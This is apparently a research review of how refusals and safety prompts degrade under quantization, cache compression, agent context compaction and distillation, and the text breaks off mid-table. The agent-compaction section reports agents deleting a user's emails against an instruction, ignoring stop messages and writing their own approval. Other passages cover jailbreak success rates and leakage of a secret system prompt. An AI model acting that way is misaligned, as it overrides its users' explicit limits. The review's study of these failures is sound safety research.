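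Q4_K_M stores about 5 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 in the usual AWQ or GPTQ file, but that difference doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Kaya converted Qwen2.5 3B to Q4_K_M and to another format that also averages 5 bits, and only the other format made the model significantly more likely to continue a harmful reply.

Kadadekar also correlated every quality measure with every safety measure within each model. Each of the 36 pairs was positively correlated in some models and negatively in others. Each correlation is based on only a few versions of a model, so the table of hidden dangers is stronger evidence.

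The study has one author and used no human labels. Google's Gemma 3 12B was the main judge. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them. None of the ten dangerous cases changed category. The requests were single messages in English, and results for models of at most 7 billion parameters may not apply to much larger ones.

### Screening by the wording of refusals

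The dangerous versions also worded their refusals differently. They used more varied openings and produced longer refusal-like text. Kadadekar turned this into a screening score, the Refusal Template Stability Index, based on four changes from the original model:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
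- the average length of a refusal

The index rescales the size of each feature's change to between 0 and 1, then takes a weighted sum, with more weight on features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and the average refusal grew by about 68 tokens. This version scored 0.43 on the index, where high risk starts at 0.40.

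With a cut-off of 0.10, the index classed 23 of the 45 versions as low-risk, and none of the ten dangerous versions were among them. The number of different openings alone would have identified nine of the ten.

These results come from the same 45 versions used to set the index. Its rescaling depends on the largest and smallest changes among them, and its weights depend on how their refusals fell. Kadadekar recomputed both with each version left out in turn and got the same result, but kept the same features and cut-offs. A new set of models could have a different normal range of wording. Kadadekar therefore calls for recalibration when the judge changes, when models exceed 13 billion parameters, or when the tests involve other languages or longer conversations. The screen also saves less work than it might appear to, because a deployer must collect replies to harmful requests to calculate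 it, and could count the refusals in those replies directly.

### Why audits of the same model disagree

Llama 3.2 1B lost the most refusals in that study but hardly changed in another. Abbas, Zia and Windridge converted it to NF4 and sent it 520 harmful requests in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026). The outcome changed for only 0.8% of the requests, and refusals fell by 0.4 points.

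Results for Llama 3.2 3B conflict as well. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions both refused over 20 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ version showed no significant change in compliance on a set of jailbreaks, and the GPTQ version complied 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different conversion software and different requests, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

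Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would change refusals in the same way. With simple 4-bit rounding, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, down from 45.0%. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B, by contrast, became more likely to produce harmful content. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, it continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

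The experiment then replaced the real rounding errors with shuffled ones or random noise of the same size. Across six such versions of each model, the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error appeared to reverse the effect, and doubling the errors made it larger. Even half-size errors lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, while the probability it gave to ordinary text barely changed. The outcome therefore depends on the particular errors a conversion produces, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise testing each copy against its original.

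Some of the disagreement comes from how refusals are measured. Abbas and colleagues found that a common kind of keyword detector recognised only a third of the refusals in a human-labelled sample, which deliberately included difficult cases. One model family used a curly apostrophe, which the detector didn't match. If quantization changes how a model phrases refusals, this kind of detector can show a loss of safety that didn't happen. An improved detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals across eight models at 4 bits, but after correction with human labels, harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points.

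Kadadekar found varied wording in the dangerous versions, so the largest losses may be overstated. When the judge model scored the replies, the largest change among GPTQ versions was 51.36 points instead of 68.18. That is still too large to dismiss, and the second judge confirmed all ten cases.

Other models kept their refusals at 4 bits or gained some. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found that refusals rose from 75.4% to 78.9% in Qwen3 8B and from 95.8% to 96.2% in Gemma 2 9B. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3 4B on 300 requests and got opposite results from two 4-bit formats. The rates below are harmful compliance as each study measured it:

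| Study | Model | 4-bit format | Original | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | NF4 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | NF4 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | NF4 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | INT4 | 14.7% | 19.0% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | AWQ | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight models under 2 billion parameters | NF4 | 28.0% | 30.6% |

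The differences for Qwen3 4B are 13 more harmful replies in one format and 11 fewer in the other. Together, these studies support Kadadekar's conclusion that a good quality score is no reason to skip a safety test, because some versions fail badly and the quality score doesn't identify them. The studies don't support a general rule that 4-bit models are unsafe.

### The refusal direction survives

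Researchers have found that many chat models have a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that largely controls whether they refuse a request. To find it, the researchers subtract the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

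In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for the direction that controls refusals in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After 8-bit quantization and AWQ, a single direction still controlled refusals, and the best place to read it was still the same layer and token position. Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, usually changed the best place to read it.

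A model can lose refusals even when its refusal direction is intact. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions, the direction stayed almost parallel to the original (cosine similarity above 0.97), including in models that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how strongly each request activated the direction. In Qwen2.5 3B the activation fell, as expected, but it fell nearly as much in other versions whose behaviour hadn't changed.

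The direction's survival is mildly encouraging for safety prompts. Zheng and colleagues found that these prompts move a model's internal representation of a request towards refusal. If they still do so after quantization, a prompt could make up for some of the lost refusals by raising m. Nobody seems to have checked whether the effect is as strong in quantized models.

### New bias behind steady averages

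Ferrara's concern about bias in compressed models has some experimental support. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions about people from different age, religious and other groups. The context never contained enough information to answer, so the correct choice was always "unknown". They asked each question five times at each precision and identified the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotyped answer.

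The share of those questions that received at least one stereotyped answer was below 1% for every model at 8 bits and between 2.2% and 5.6% at 4 bits. At 3 bits, it was 6.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, 17.7% for Mistral 7B and 21.1% for Phi-3.5-mini. Mistral had the most new bias at 4 bits, but its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 2.8%. Phi-3.5-mini's perplexity worsened by 10.5%, which a deployer might have noticed.

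Selecting questions that started with no stereotyped answers exaggerates the problem, because results on those questions can only get worse. But across all questions, stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5% to 24.2% between the original precision and 3 bits, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Answering "unknown" resembles refusing because the model has been trained to withhold an answer it could easily give. Both behaviors can weaken while general ability seems intact.

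### Testing the prompt itself

Instruction-following scores offer indirect evidence about safety prompts. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's scores changed little across GGUF formats on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as word limits. A 3-bit version scored 79.14, compared with 77.63 for the 6-bit version and 78.79 for the 8-bit version. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) found that Phi-4-mini lost its ability to follow instructions at 2 bits, while a larger Qwen3 model's modest score fell only from 28.3 to 24.4.

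These tests measure whether a model does what its user wants, but a safety prompt has to override the user's request. The two abilities can change separately. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 4B, AWQ reduced instruction-following by 5.7 points but also reduced harmful compliance, whereas INT4 left instruction-following almost unchanged and increased harmful compliance.

*MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting quantized models with a separate detector that screens each request before it reaches the model. The detector may protect users, but its success wouldn't show whether the model still obeys a safety prompt.

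No published study appears to have tested one safety prompt, with and without, at several precisions. The experiment would be simple and cheap. For each precision b, it would measure

E(b) = r₀(b) − r₁(b)

on the same requests, with b running from the original 16 bits down to 2. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B would be good models to start with, because 4-bit versions of both lost many refusals in one study and few or none in others. Each format would need more than one conversion, since results depend on the particular rounding errors.

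A third condition, with a neutral system prompt of similar length, would separate the effect of the safety wording from that of any added text. The test also needs harmless requests. A prompt mainly changes how willing a model is to refuse, so one that restores refusals in a compressed model might make it refuse harmless requests too. Gupta and Tanwisuth also found that prompts shift replies towards clarifying questions and safe help, which the graders should record separately from compliance.

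Everything else must stay fixed, including the sampling settings and how requests are batched. In an example from *Q-resafe* (2025), lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of replies, from 0.9 to 0.7 got past a refusal. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the order in which an 8-bit model processed 520 requests in batches, the refusal label changed for 35 of them, compared with one at 16 bits. The key-value cache, which stores the processed prompt, should stay at full precision because compressing it is a separate change. People should also label a sample of replies at every precision, in case the automated judge makes different mistakes on compressed models.

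Hypothetical results show why both rates are necessary:

| Version | No prompt (r₀) | With prompt (r₁) | Effect (E, points) | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 4% | 16 | 80% |
| 4-bit version A | 40% | 8% | 32 | 80% |
| 4-bit version B | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
| 4-bit version C | 20% | 14% | 6 | 30% |

Versions A and B would look equally unsafe in an audit without a safety prompt, but users of B would see three times as many failures. The same audit would show no change in version C, even though its failure rate in use had risen from 4% to 14%. The steady IFEval scores and intact refusal direction make an outcome like C seem less likely at 4 bits than at 2, but a deployer can rule it out only by testing the compressed model with the safety prompt.

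## Compressed memory: when the safety instruction itself is lost

A deployer can lose a safety prompt without changing the model's weights. After reading the prompt, the model works from a stored form of it, which deployers often shrink to save memory. They can delete parts of it, keep it at lower precision or replace a long history with a short summary. Several experiments have tested how these methods affect a rule in the prompt itself.

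### What the cache holds and what eviction removes

When a model reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. To write the next token, the layer computes a third list, the query, compares it with every stored key and takes a weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. The key-value cache stores the keys and values so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. If the entries for an instruction disappear from the cache, the model can no longer look up that instruction.

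The cache grows with every token, so many systems evict some of its entries. System prompts are an obvious target because the same text precedes every conversation, and a deployer can compress it once and reuse the result. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, compared five eviction methods on system prompts that contained a confidentiality rule and a task instruction:

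| Method | Entries it keeps | Instruction that survives best |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first four and the most recent | The last one |
| H2O | Those with the highest average attention from later tokens | The last one |
| SnapKV | Those that the last few tokens attend to most | The last one |
| TOVA | Those that the final token attends to most | The confidentiality rule, in either order |
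| K-Norm | Those with the smallest keys | The first one, slightly |

Tokens mostly attend to their neighbours, which is why H2O and SnapKV tend to discard early text. This works well enough when the whole prompt is about one thing, but badly when the prompt opens with a rule unrelated to the task that follows.

Suppose a prompt has an 80-token confidentiality rule followed by a 120-token task instruction, and the deployer evicts 40% of the cache entries. StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 entries and the last 116, so the rule loses 95% of its entries and the task instruction loses 3%.

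### A confidentiality rule that fails before the task does

The team ran its main experiment on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 IFEval prompts that Mu and colleagues had rewritten as system prompts. Under the added rule, the model had to keep its instructions secret and give a fixed refusal if anyone asked for them. The team compressed only the system prompt, evicting up to 90% of its entries (a compression ratio of 0.9).

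They then tested each compressed prompt with an ordinary request, to see whether the model still followed the task instruction, and with a direct request for the instructions, to see whether it still followed the rule. They scored leakage by how much of the task instruction's text reappeared in the reply.

With the rule placed first, most methods hardly affected task-following, even at very high compression ratios. Leakage started low but rose sharply as compression increased, especially with StreamingLLM and SnapKV, which evicted far more of the rule than of the task instruction. It peaked at moderate ratios and fell again at extreme ones, because the model had lost so much of the text that it had little left to reveal. A deployer who tested only extreme compression could wrongly conclude that the rule still worked.

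Putting the rule last made task-following degrade quickly, although the results weren't an exact reversal of the first ones and varied by method and model. Moving a safety rule to the end of the prompt may protect it but weaken whatever it displaces.

The researchers tried two repairs. The first was a whitelist, which protects chosen tokens from eviction. They protected the words that forbid disclosure and specify the refusal, and evicted more of everything else to keep the same ratio. The second, fair eviction, requires the same share of each instruction to survive:

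b₁ ÷ n₁ = b₂ ÷ n₂

where n is the number of entries in an instruction and b the number kept. In the example above, a fair version of StreamingLLM would keep 49 of the rule's 80 entries and 71 of the task's 120.

To score a repair, the team averaged the gain in task accuracy and the fall in leakage. These are the scores in points, averaged over compression ratios from 0.4 to 0.7:

| Method | Whitelist, Llama 3 | Whitelist, Qwen2.5 | Fair eviction, Llama 3 | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 |
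|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 19.6 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| SnapKV | 5.1 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| TOVA | 2.8 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| H2O | 2.0 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| K-Norm | 0.1 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

A score of 22 could mean 44 points less leakage with task accuracy unchanged. Both repairs clearly help StreamingLLM, but several of the smallest gains are within their reported margins. Someone also has to mark which tokens matter or where each instruction begins. Above a ratio of 0.7, the whitelisted words alone no longer fit in the cache.

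### Refusals that do not depend on the prompt

Only the prompt tells a model to keep its instructions confidential, but developers train models to refuse dangerous requests even without a prompt. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such refusals on Qwen2.5 3B. Each input contained a system prompt with safety instructions, followed by 2,048 tokens of neutral filler and one of 200 harmful requests. The team evicted everything from the model's memory except the first four entries and the most recent 30%, which removed nearly all of the safety instructions.

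A trained classifier measured a rise in refusals from 99.0% to 99.5%. A keyword detector measured a drop from 98.0% to 80.5%, mostly because the model was declining in different words. A person checked 56 replies on which the two measures disagreed and found that the classifier was right about 53.

The team repeated the test with no system prompt, and the classifier's figure fell from 99.5% to 97.5%. The model refused almost everything with or without the prompt, so the prompt had hardly any failures to prevent. The result shows that trained refusals can persist without the safety text, at least on easy requests. On 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the classifier's figure showed a real loss, from 97.0% to 92.5%.

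In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) propose protecting refusals by changing the score used to choose which cache entries to keep. The new score accounts for directions in the keys that are associated with harmful prompts, but the method makes the model slightly less useful.

### Storing the cache at lower precision

A deployer can also keep every cache entry but store it with fewer bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with their weights at full precision, and measured how many of each model's original refusals turned into compliance. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8%. Gemma 2 9B lost almost none at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Qwen2.5 7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already risen drastically at 6 bits, so an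 ordinary quality check would have caught the problem.

This team did test safety system prompts, which helped at 3 and 4 bits. At 2 bits they reduced the share of refusals lost by 35 percentage points on Mistral 7B, 33 on Mistral Small and 23 on Mixtral, but increased it by 11 points on Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers link the difference to where a model's refusals are most easily damaged. In Qwen the damage is concentrated in the first layers, while in the Mistral models it is spread over many. A safety prompt must pass through the same damaged layers as the request, which may be why it didn't help Qwen at 2 bits.

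Repairs to the cache worked better there. For Qwen at 4 bits, keeping the first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. For Gemma at 2 bits, giving each group of 64 channels its own rounding scale cut the loss from about 92% to 2.7%.

### Requests turned into compact vectors

Context compression goes further. Before the main model reads the text, a second network, the encoder, replaces it with a small set of vectors that carry its meaning. Products normally compress long documents and leave the user's question as text. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed the whole request instead, to see whether preserving its meaning was enough to preserve refusals. They used no safety prompt, so their results concern r₀.

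They tested two kinds of encoder. An in-context autoencoder (ICAE) always produces the same number of vectors, and ARC-Encoder produces more for longer texts. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused:

| Model and encoder | Test set | Plain text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | AdvBench | 62.7% | 20.4% |
| | HarmBench | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | AdvBench | 99.6% | 91.0% |
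| | HarmBench | 99.0% | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC | AdvBench | 42.9% | 31.5% |
| | HarmBench | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | AdvBench | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| | HarmBench | 84.0% | 47.5% |

Refusals fell in every case. The researchers attribute this to encoder training, which rewards preserving a text's meaning but not whatever else in it triggers a refusal. To check, they trained probes on the two ICAE models to find the refusal direction at each layer. Harmful requests that the model had refused as plain text scored positive along that direction, but after compression they scored negative and closely resembled requests the model would answer.

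Their repair, Memory Steering, uses a sentence of safety text to correct the vectors. They compressed each training request twice, once as written and once with a note added saying that it violated the model's safety guidelines. The average difference between the two versions, Δ, shows how such a note moves each vector. When a new request arrives, the method changes its k-th vector mₖ to

mₖ + α pₖ Δₖ

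where pₖ is a small classifier's estimate that the vector carries harmful intent and α sets the strength. In effect, this adds a self-reminder to the compressed request, but only where the request looks harmful.

With α at 1, Mistral v0.2 refused 67.3% of the AdvBench requests, more than when they were given as plain text. On HarmBench, it needed α at 2 to return to its original refusal rate of 57.5%. The classifier kept refusals of harmless requests near zero, and they rose substantially without it, especially on Llama 2. The method needs a fixed number of vectors, so it doesn't work with ARC-Encoder.

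### Agents that summarise their own history

An agent working on a long task eventually fills its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarizes the session and the software replaces the history with that summary. The agent then loses any rule the summary left out.

Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, reported such a case in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent started deleting messages. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post that Willison reproduced.

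Some of the facts are uncertain. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The explanation is Yue's own, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed something. Screenshots also show the agent carrying on after three messages telling it to stop, which the loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain.

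Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, an inbox of 460 emails and OpenClaw's summarising prompt. They produced 20 summaries and continued the session from each one five times, with short messages such as "Keep going" that never authorised a deletion. No session contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 of the 100 continuations did afterwards.

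Only 25 of those sessions used a summary that kept the rule. Deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. The sessions share 20 summaries, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would, but the difference is large.

The team also measured how often summaries keep users' rules in general, by planting rules in long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, mostly of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. With OpenClaw's prompt, which has a heading for constraints, GPT-5.4 mini kept 98% of the rules in research sessions but 6.7% in chats. Safety rules usually come at the start of a session, and rules near the end were kept more often. In tool-using sessions, gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt kept 36% of rules from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end.

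A rule in the system prompt is much better protected, because many frameworks leave the system message out of compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) put the same company rules in different places and compared violations before and after compaction. Violations did not increase when the rules were in a preserved system message. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rules were in a user's instruction, 45 when they were in the agent's memory, and 33 when they came from a tool.

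Chen's main experiment tested seven models on nine tasks, with the rules placed outside the system message. The models broke the rules in 47% of episodes when the rules were not stated, 0% when they were in view and 30% after compaction. Compaction therefore reduced E, the effect of stating a rule, from 47 points to 17. Nearly all of the increase in violations involved rules that only the deployer could have supplied, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. Violations of those rules rose by 50 points, compared with an average of 6 points for rules against things the models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

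How often an agent broke the rules depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A deployer who switches to a cheaper summarising model could therefore lose a rule without changing the prompt or the agent model.

Both studies propose storing rules separately and adding them back after each summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model pick out rules from each user message as it arrived, which preserved 90% to 95% of them. Chen copied the rule word for word, which added about 47 tokens. Violations returned to 0%, and the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions.

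The result was less reassuring in the inbox experiment, where restating Yue's rule after compaction only reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Chen's agents had to make one decision right after seeing the rule, whereas the inbox agent still had hundreds of emails to work through, and at least one summary had changed its task to deleting them. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote its own approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked the user for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn.

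## Distillation: moving the fix from the prompt into the weights

Context distillation can make a safety prompt unnecessary by training a model to behave without the prompt as it previously did with it. Companies also distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and may then run the smaller model with the prompt they wrote for the larger one. There is reasonable evidence that context distillation preserves a prompt's effect, but very little on how well the larger model's prompt works on the smaller one.

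### Training a model to act as if it had read the prompt

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Its length, about 4,600 words, filled much of the context window and required extra computation on every request.

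Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from showing it the prompt. A model shown the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts that 64 comes next. Fine-tuning it on that list instead makes it better at predicting such lists, but doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new text.

Context distillation therefore uses two copies of the model. One keeps the original weights and reads the prompt C followed by some other text X. The other, with adjustable weights θ, reads only X. Each copy gives a probability for every possible next token, and training reduces the gap between them:

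L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Suppose that after a harmful request the prompted copy has a 90% chance of opening with a refusal and a 10% chance of opening with compliance, while the unprompted copy's chances are 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.79. If training moves the unprompted copy to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

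The distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. People comparing replies preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss. None of the 14 conversations contained a refusal, so the experiment tested general good conduct more than obedience to a safety rule.

### How much of a safety prompt carries over

Newer methods train the student on its own replies. The student answers without the prompt, and the teacher, which sees the prompt, computes its own probabilities for each token of that answer. Training on these probabilities corrects mistakes the student makes, which a fixed set of texts may not contain.

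Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, tried this at Microsoft with a system prompt for identifying hateful and abusive statements. These are the shares of 500 test statements that each model classified correctly:

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
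| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% |

The distilled models beat the prompted ones, probably because they had been trained on similar statements. But the task was to recognise abusive text, which is a different skill from refusing to produce it.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They distilled three prompts of increasing strictness. The mildest was a single line telling the model to "never comply with harmful prompts; refuse silently". The firm prompt stated that the request was harmful and required a short refusal. The strict prompt also ruled out partial help and safer alternatives.

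For each prompt, the team measured a flip rate, the share of HarmBench requests on which adding the prompt turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. Subtracting the flip rate from r₀ gives a rough estimate of r₁. The last column shows the failure rate after distillation, with no prompt in place:

| Model | Prompt | No prompt (r₀) | Flip rate | Estimated r₁ | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mild | 83.2% | 11.0% | 72% | 73.0% |
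| | Firm | 83.2% | 71.3% | 12% | 11.4% |
| | Strict | 83.2% | 77.5% | 6% | 5.1% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Mild | 88.2% | 9.0% | 79% | 75.8% |
| | Firm | 88.2% | 35.0% | 53% | 40.1% |
| | Strict | 88.2% | 54.3% | 34% | 34.7% |

On both models, distillation preserved essentially all of the prompt's effect, so the strength of the fix depended on the strength of the prompt. The estimates don't count answers that the prompt made worse, and the distilled figures come from the checkpoints with the best test scores, which makes distillation look better. The same subtraction doesn't work for a third model, Qwen3-1.7B. Its flip rate for the strict prompt (66.3%) is higher than its reported r₀ (63.0%), so the two figures must come from slightly different measurements.

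A deployer could not just add the firm or strict prompt to a product, because each tells the model that the next request is harmful. During training, Fu and colleagues knew which requests were harmful and gave the teacher the opposite instruction for harmless ones. The student saw neither instruction and had to learn to tell the requests apart, so the distilled fix can be used on requests that nobody has sorted.

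After full training with the strict prompt on 40,000 requests, Qwen3-8B complied with 1.8% of the HarmBench requests, down from 35.7%, but it also refused 11.3% of one set of harmless requests, up from 0.5%. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals on that set rose from zero to 20.8%. Average scores on mathematics, science and coding changed by less than four points for all five models.

Distillation protected against some jailbreaks better than others. An attack that writes the first words of a compliant reply for the model succeeded 13% of the time on the original Qwen3-8B and never on the distilled one. An attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request in response to refusals still succeeded 12.8% of the time after distillation, down from 29.8%. For 61.6% of the harmful tasks, at least one jailbreak from a human-written collection still worked on the distilled Qwen3-8B, and on the other four models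 the figure was above 96%.

A prompted teacher may also be unreliable. In *SafeSteer* (2026), on all four models, students of prompted teachers complied with harmful requests more often than students of teachers whose internal activations the researchers had pushed towards refusal. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses a refusal prompt to generate safe answers, then fine-tunes the model on the ones that pass a filter. The method assumes that the model already has some safety knowledge from earlier training, so it has nothing to distil if the prompt can't bring out a refusal.

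*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) offers a halfway option between writing a prompt and retraining the weights. It distils the judgements of a separate safety model into a "soft prompt", a short series of learned vectors placed in the input in place of words. The soft prompt added less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation. It does not change the weights, but it is probably less portable than a written prompt, because training fits its vectors to one model.

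### A smaller student under the old prompt

Companies that distil models to save money usually train on ordinary tasks. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* tested how this affects small chat models that already refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained three such models on Dolly's everyday instructions to imitate larger models from the same families. The training objective gave equal weight to matching the larger model's probabilities and reproducing the reference answers.

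They formatted the training examples either as plain text or with the chat template. All the tests below used the chat template, as a real product would, and show harmful compliance:

| Student | Test set | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
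| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Distillation with the chat template raised compliance on every model and both test sets. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage to Gemma and Qwen, so training on harmless answers probably causes much of the damage, with or without a teacher. Training on plain text did less damage but also improved usefulness less. Lyu and colleagues similarly found, in their work on safety prompts, that training in the format used at deployment weakened refusals most.

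Distillation with the chat template also changed the refusal direction inside the models. Its cosine similarity with the original was only 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.97 or more after distillation on plain text. Quantized models can lose most of their refusals while this direction stays nearly unchanged, so distillation and quantization probably weaken refusals in different ways.

Training a model to imitate safe answers can also make it less safe. For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained their five models on SafeChain, a collection of safe answers from a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. On HarmBench, R1-Distill-8B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.8% to 52.6%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 35.7% to 49.1%, though that model did improve on a set of jailbreaks.

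In that study, the distilled reasoning models R1-Distill 1.5B and 8B started with failure rates of 88.2% and 70.8%. The results don't include R1 or the two models before DeepSeek trained them to imitate it, so they can't show how much safety the models lost in distillation and how much they already lacked.

None of these studies gives the same safety prompt to a teacher and its student, or compares how well the two obey a system prompt. The flip rates come closest, since they show the effect of one prompt on several small models. The strict prompt corrected 77.5% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers but only 54.3% of R1-Distill-1.5B's, even though the latter had more unsafe answers to correct. A deployer who moved from Qwen3-0.6B to R1-Distill-1.5B with the same prompt would have lost much of the protection. Still, the student project at Harvard found that ordinary safety prompts greatly increased refusals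 in a distilled reasoning model.

A prompt that suits a large model can harm a small one. Askell and colleagues' long prompt improved coding in their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters but made the smaller ones clearly worse. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write down lessons from mathematics problems it had attempted. The lessons helped Qwen3-8B, but pasting them into the prompts of smaller Qwen3 models could lower those models' scores. Training the smaller models to imitate Qwen3-8B while it used the lessons did help them. Both results are reasons to doubt that a long list of safety rules will work as well on a student as on its teacher, though neither concerns refusals.

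The result probably also depends on whether the student sees the safety prompt during distillation. If only the teacher sees it, and the examples include harmful requests, the student can learn to refuse without it. If both see it and every example is harmless, the student may learn to answer helpfully when the prompt is present, as Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. This is an inference from fine-tuning, but it is easy to test by measuring r₀ and r₁ on the teacher and on students trained each way.

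### Whether a fix in the weights lasts

If prompt-based fixes are only stopgaps, a fault that returns when someone deletes a line of the prompt isn't properly fixed until training removes it from the weights. Even then, later training can change the weights again and may bring the fault back.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) removed Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusals by suppressing the refusal direction, then trained the damaged model to be harmless again. The only safety signal came from probes on the model's activations, and training pushed the activations towards what the probes classed as harmless. On 40 dangerous requests, one version scored 0.09 for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly better than the original Llama.

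The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 400 conversations, using LoRA and three random seeds, and varied the share of harmful conversations:

| Model | Before | No harmful data | 20% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
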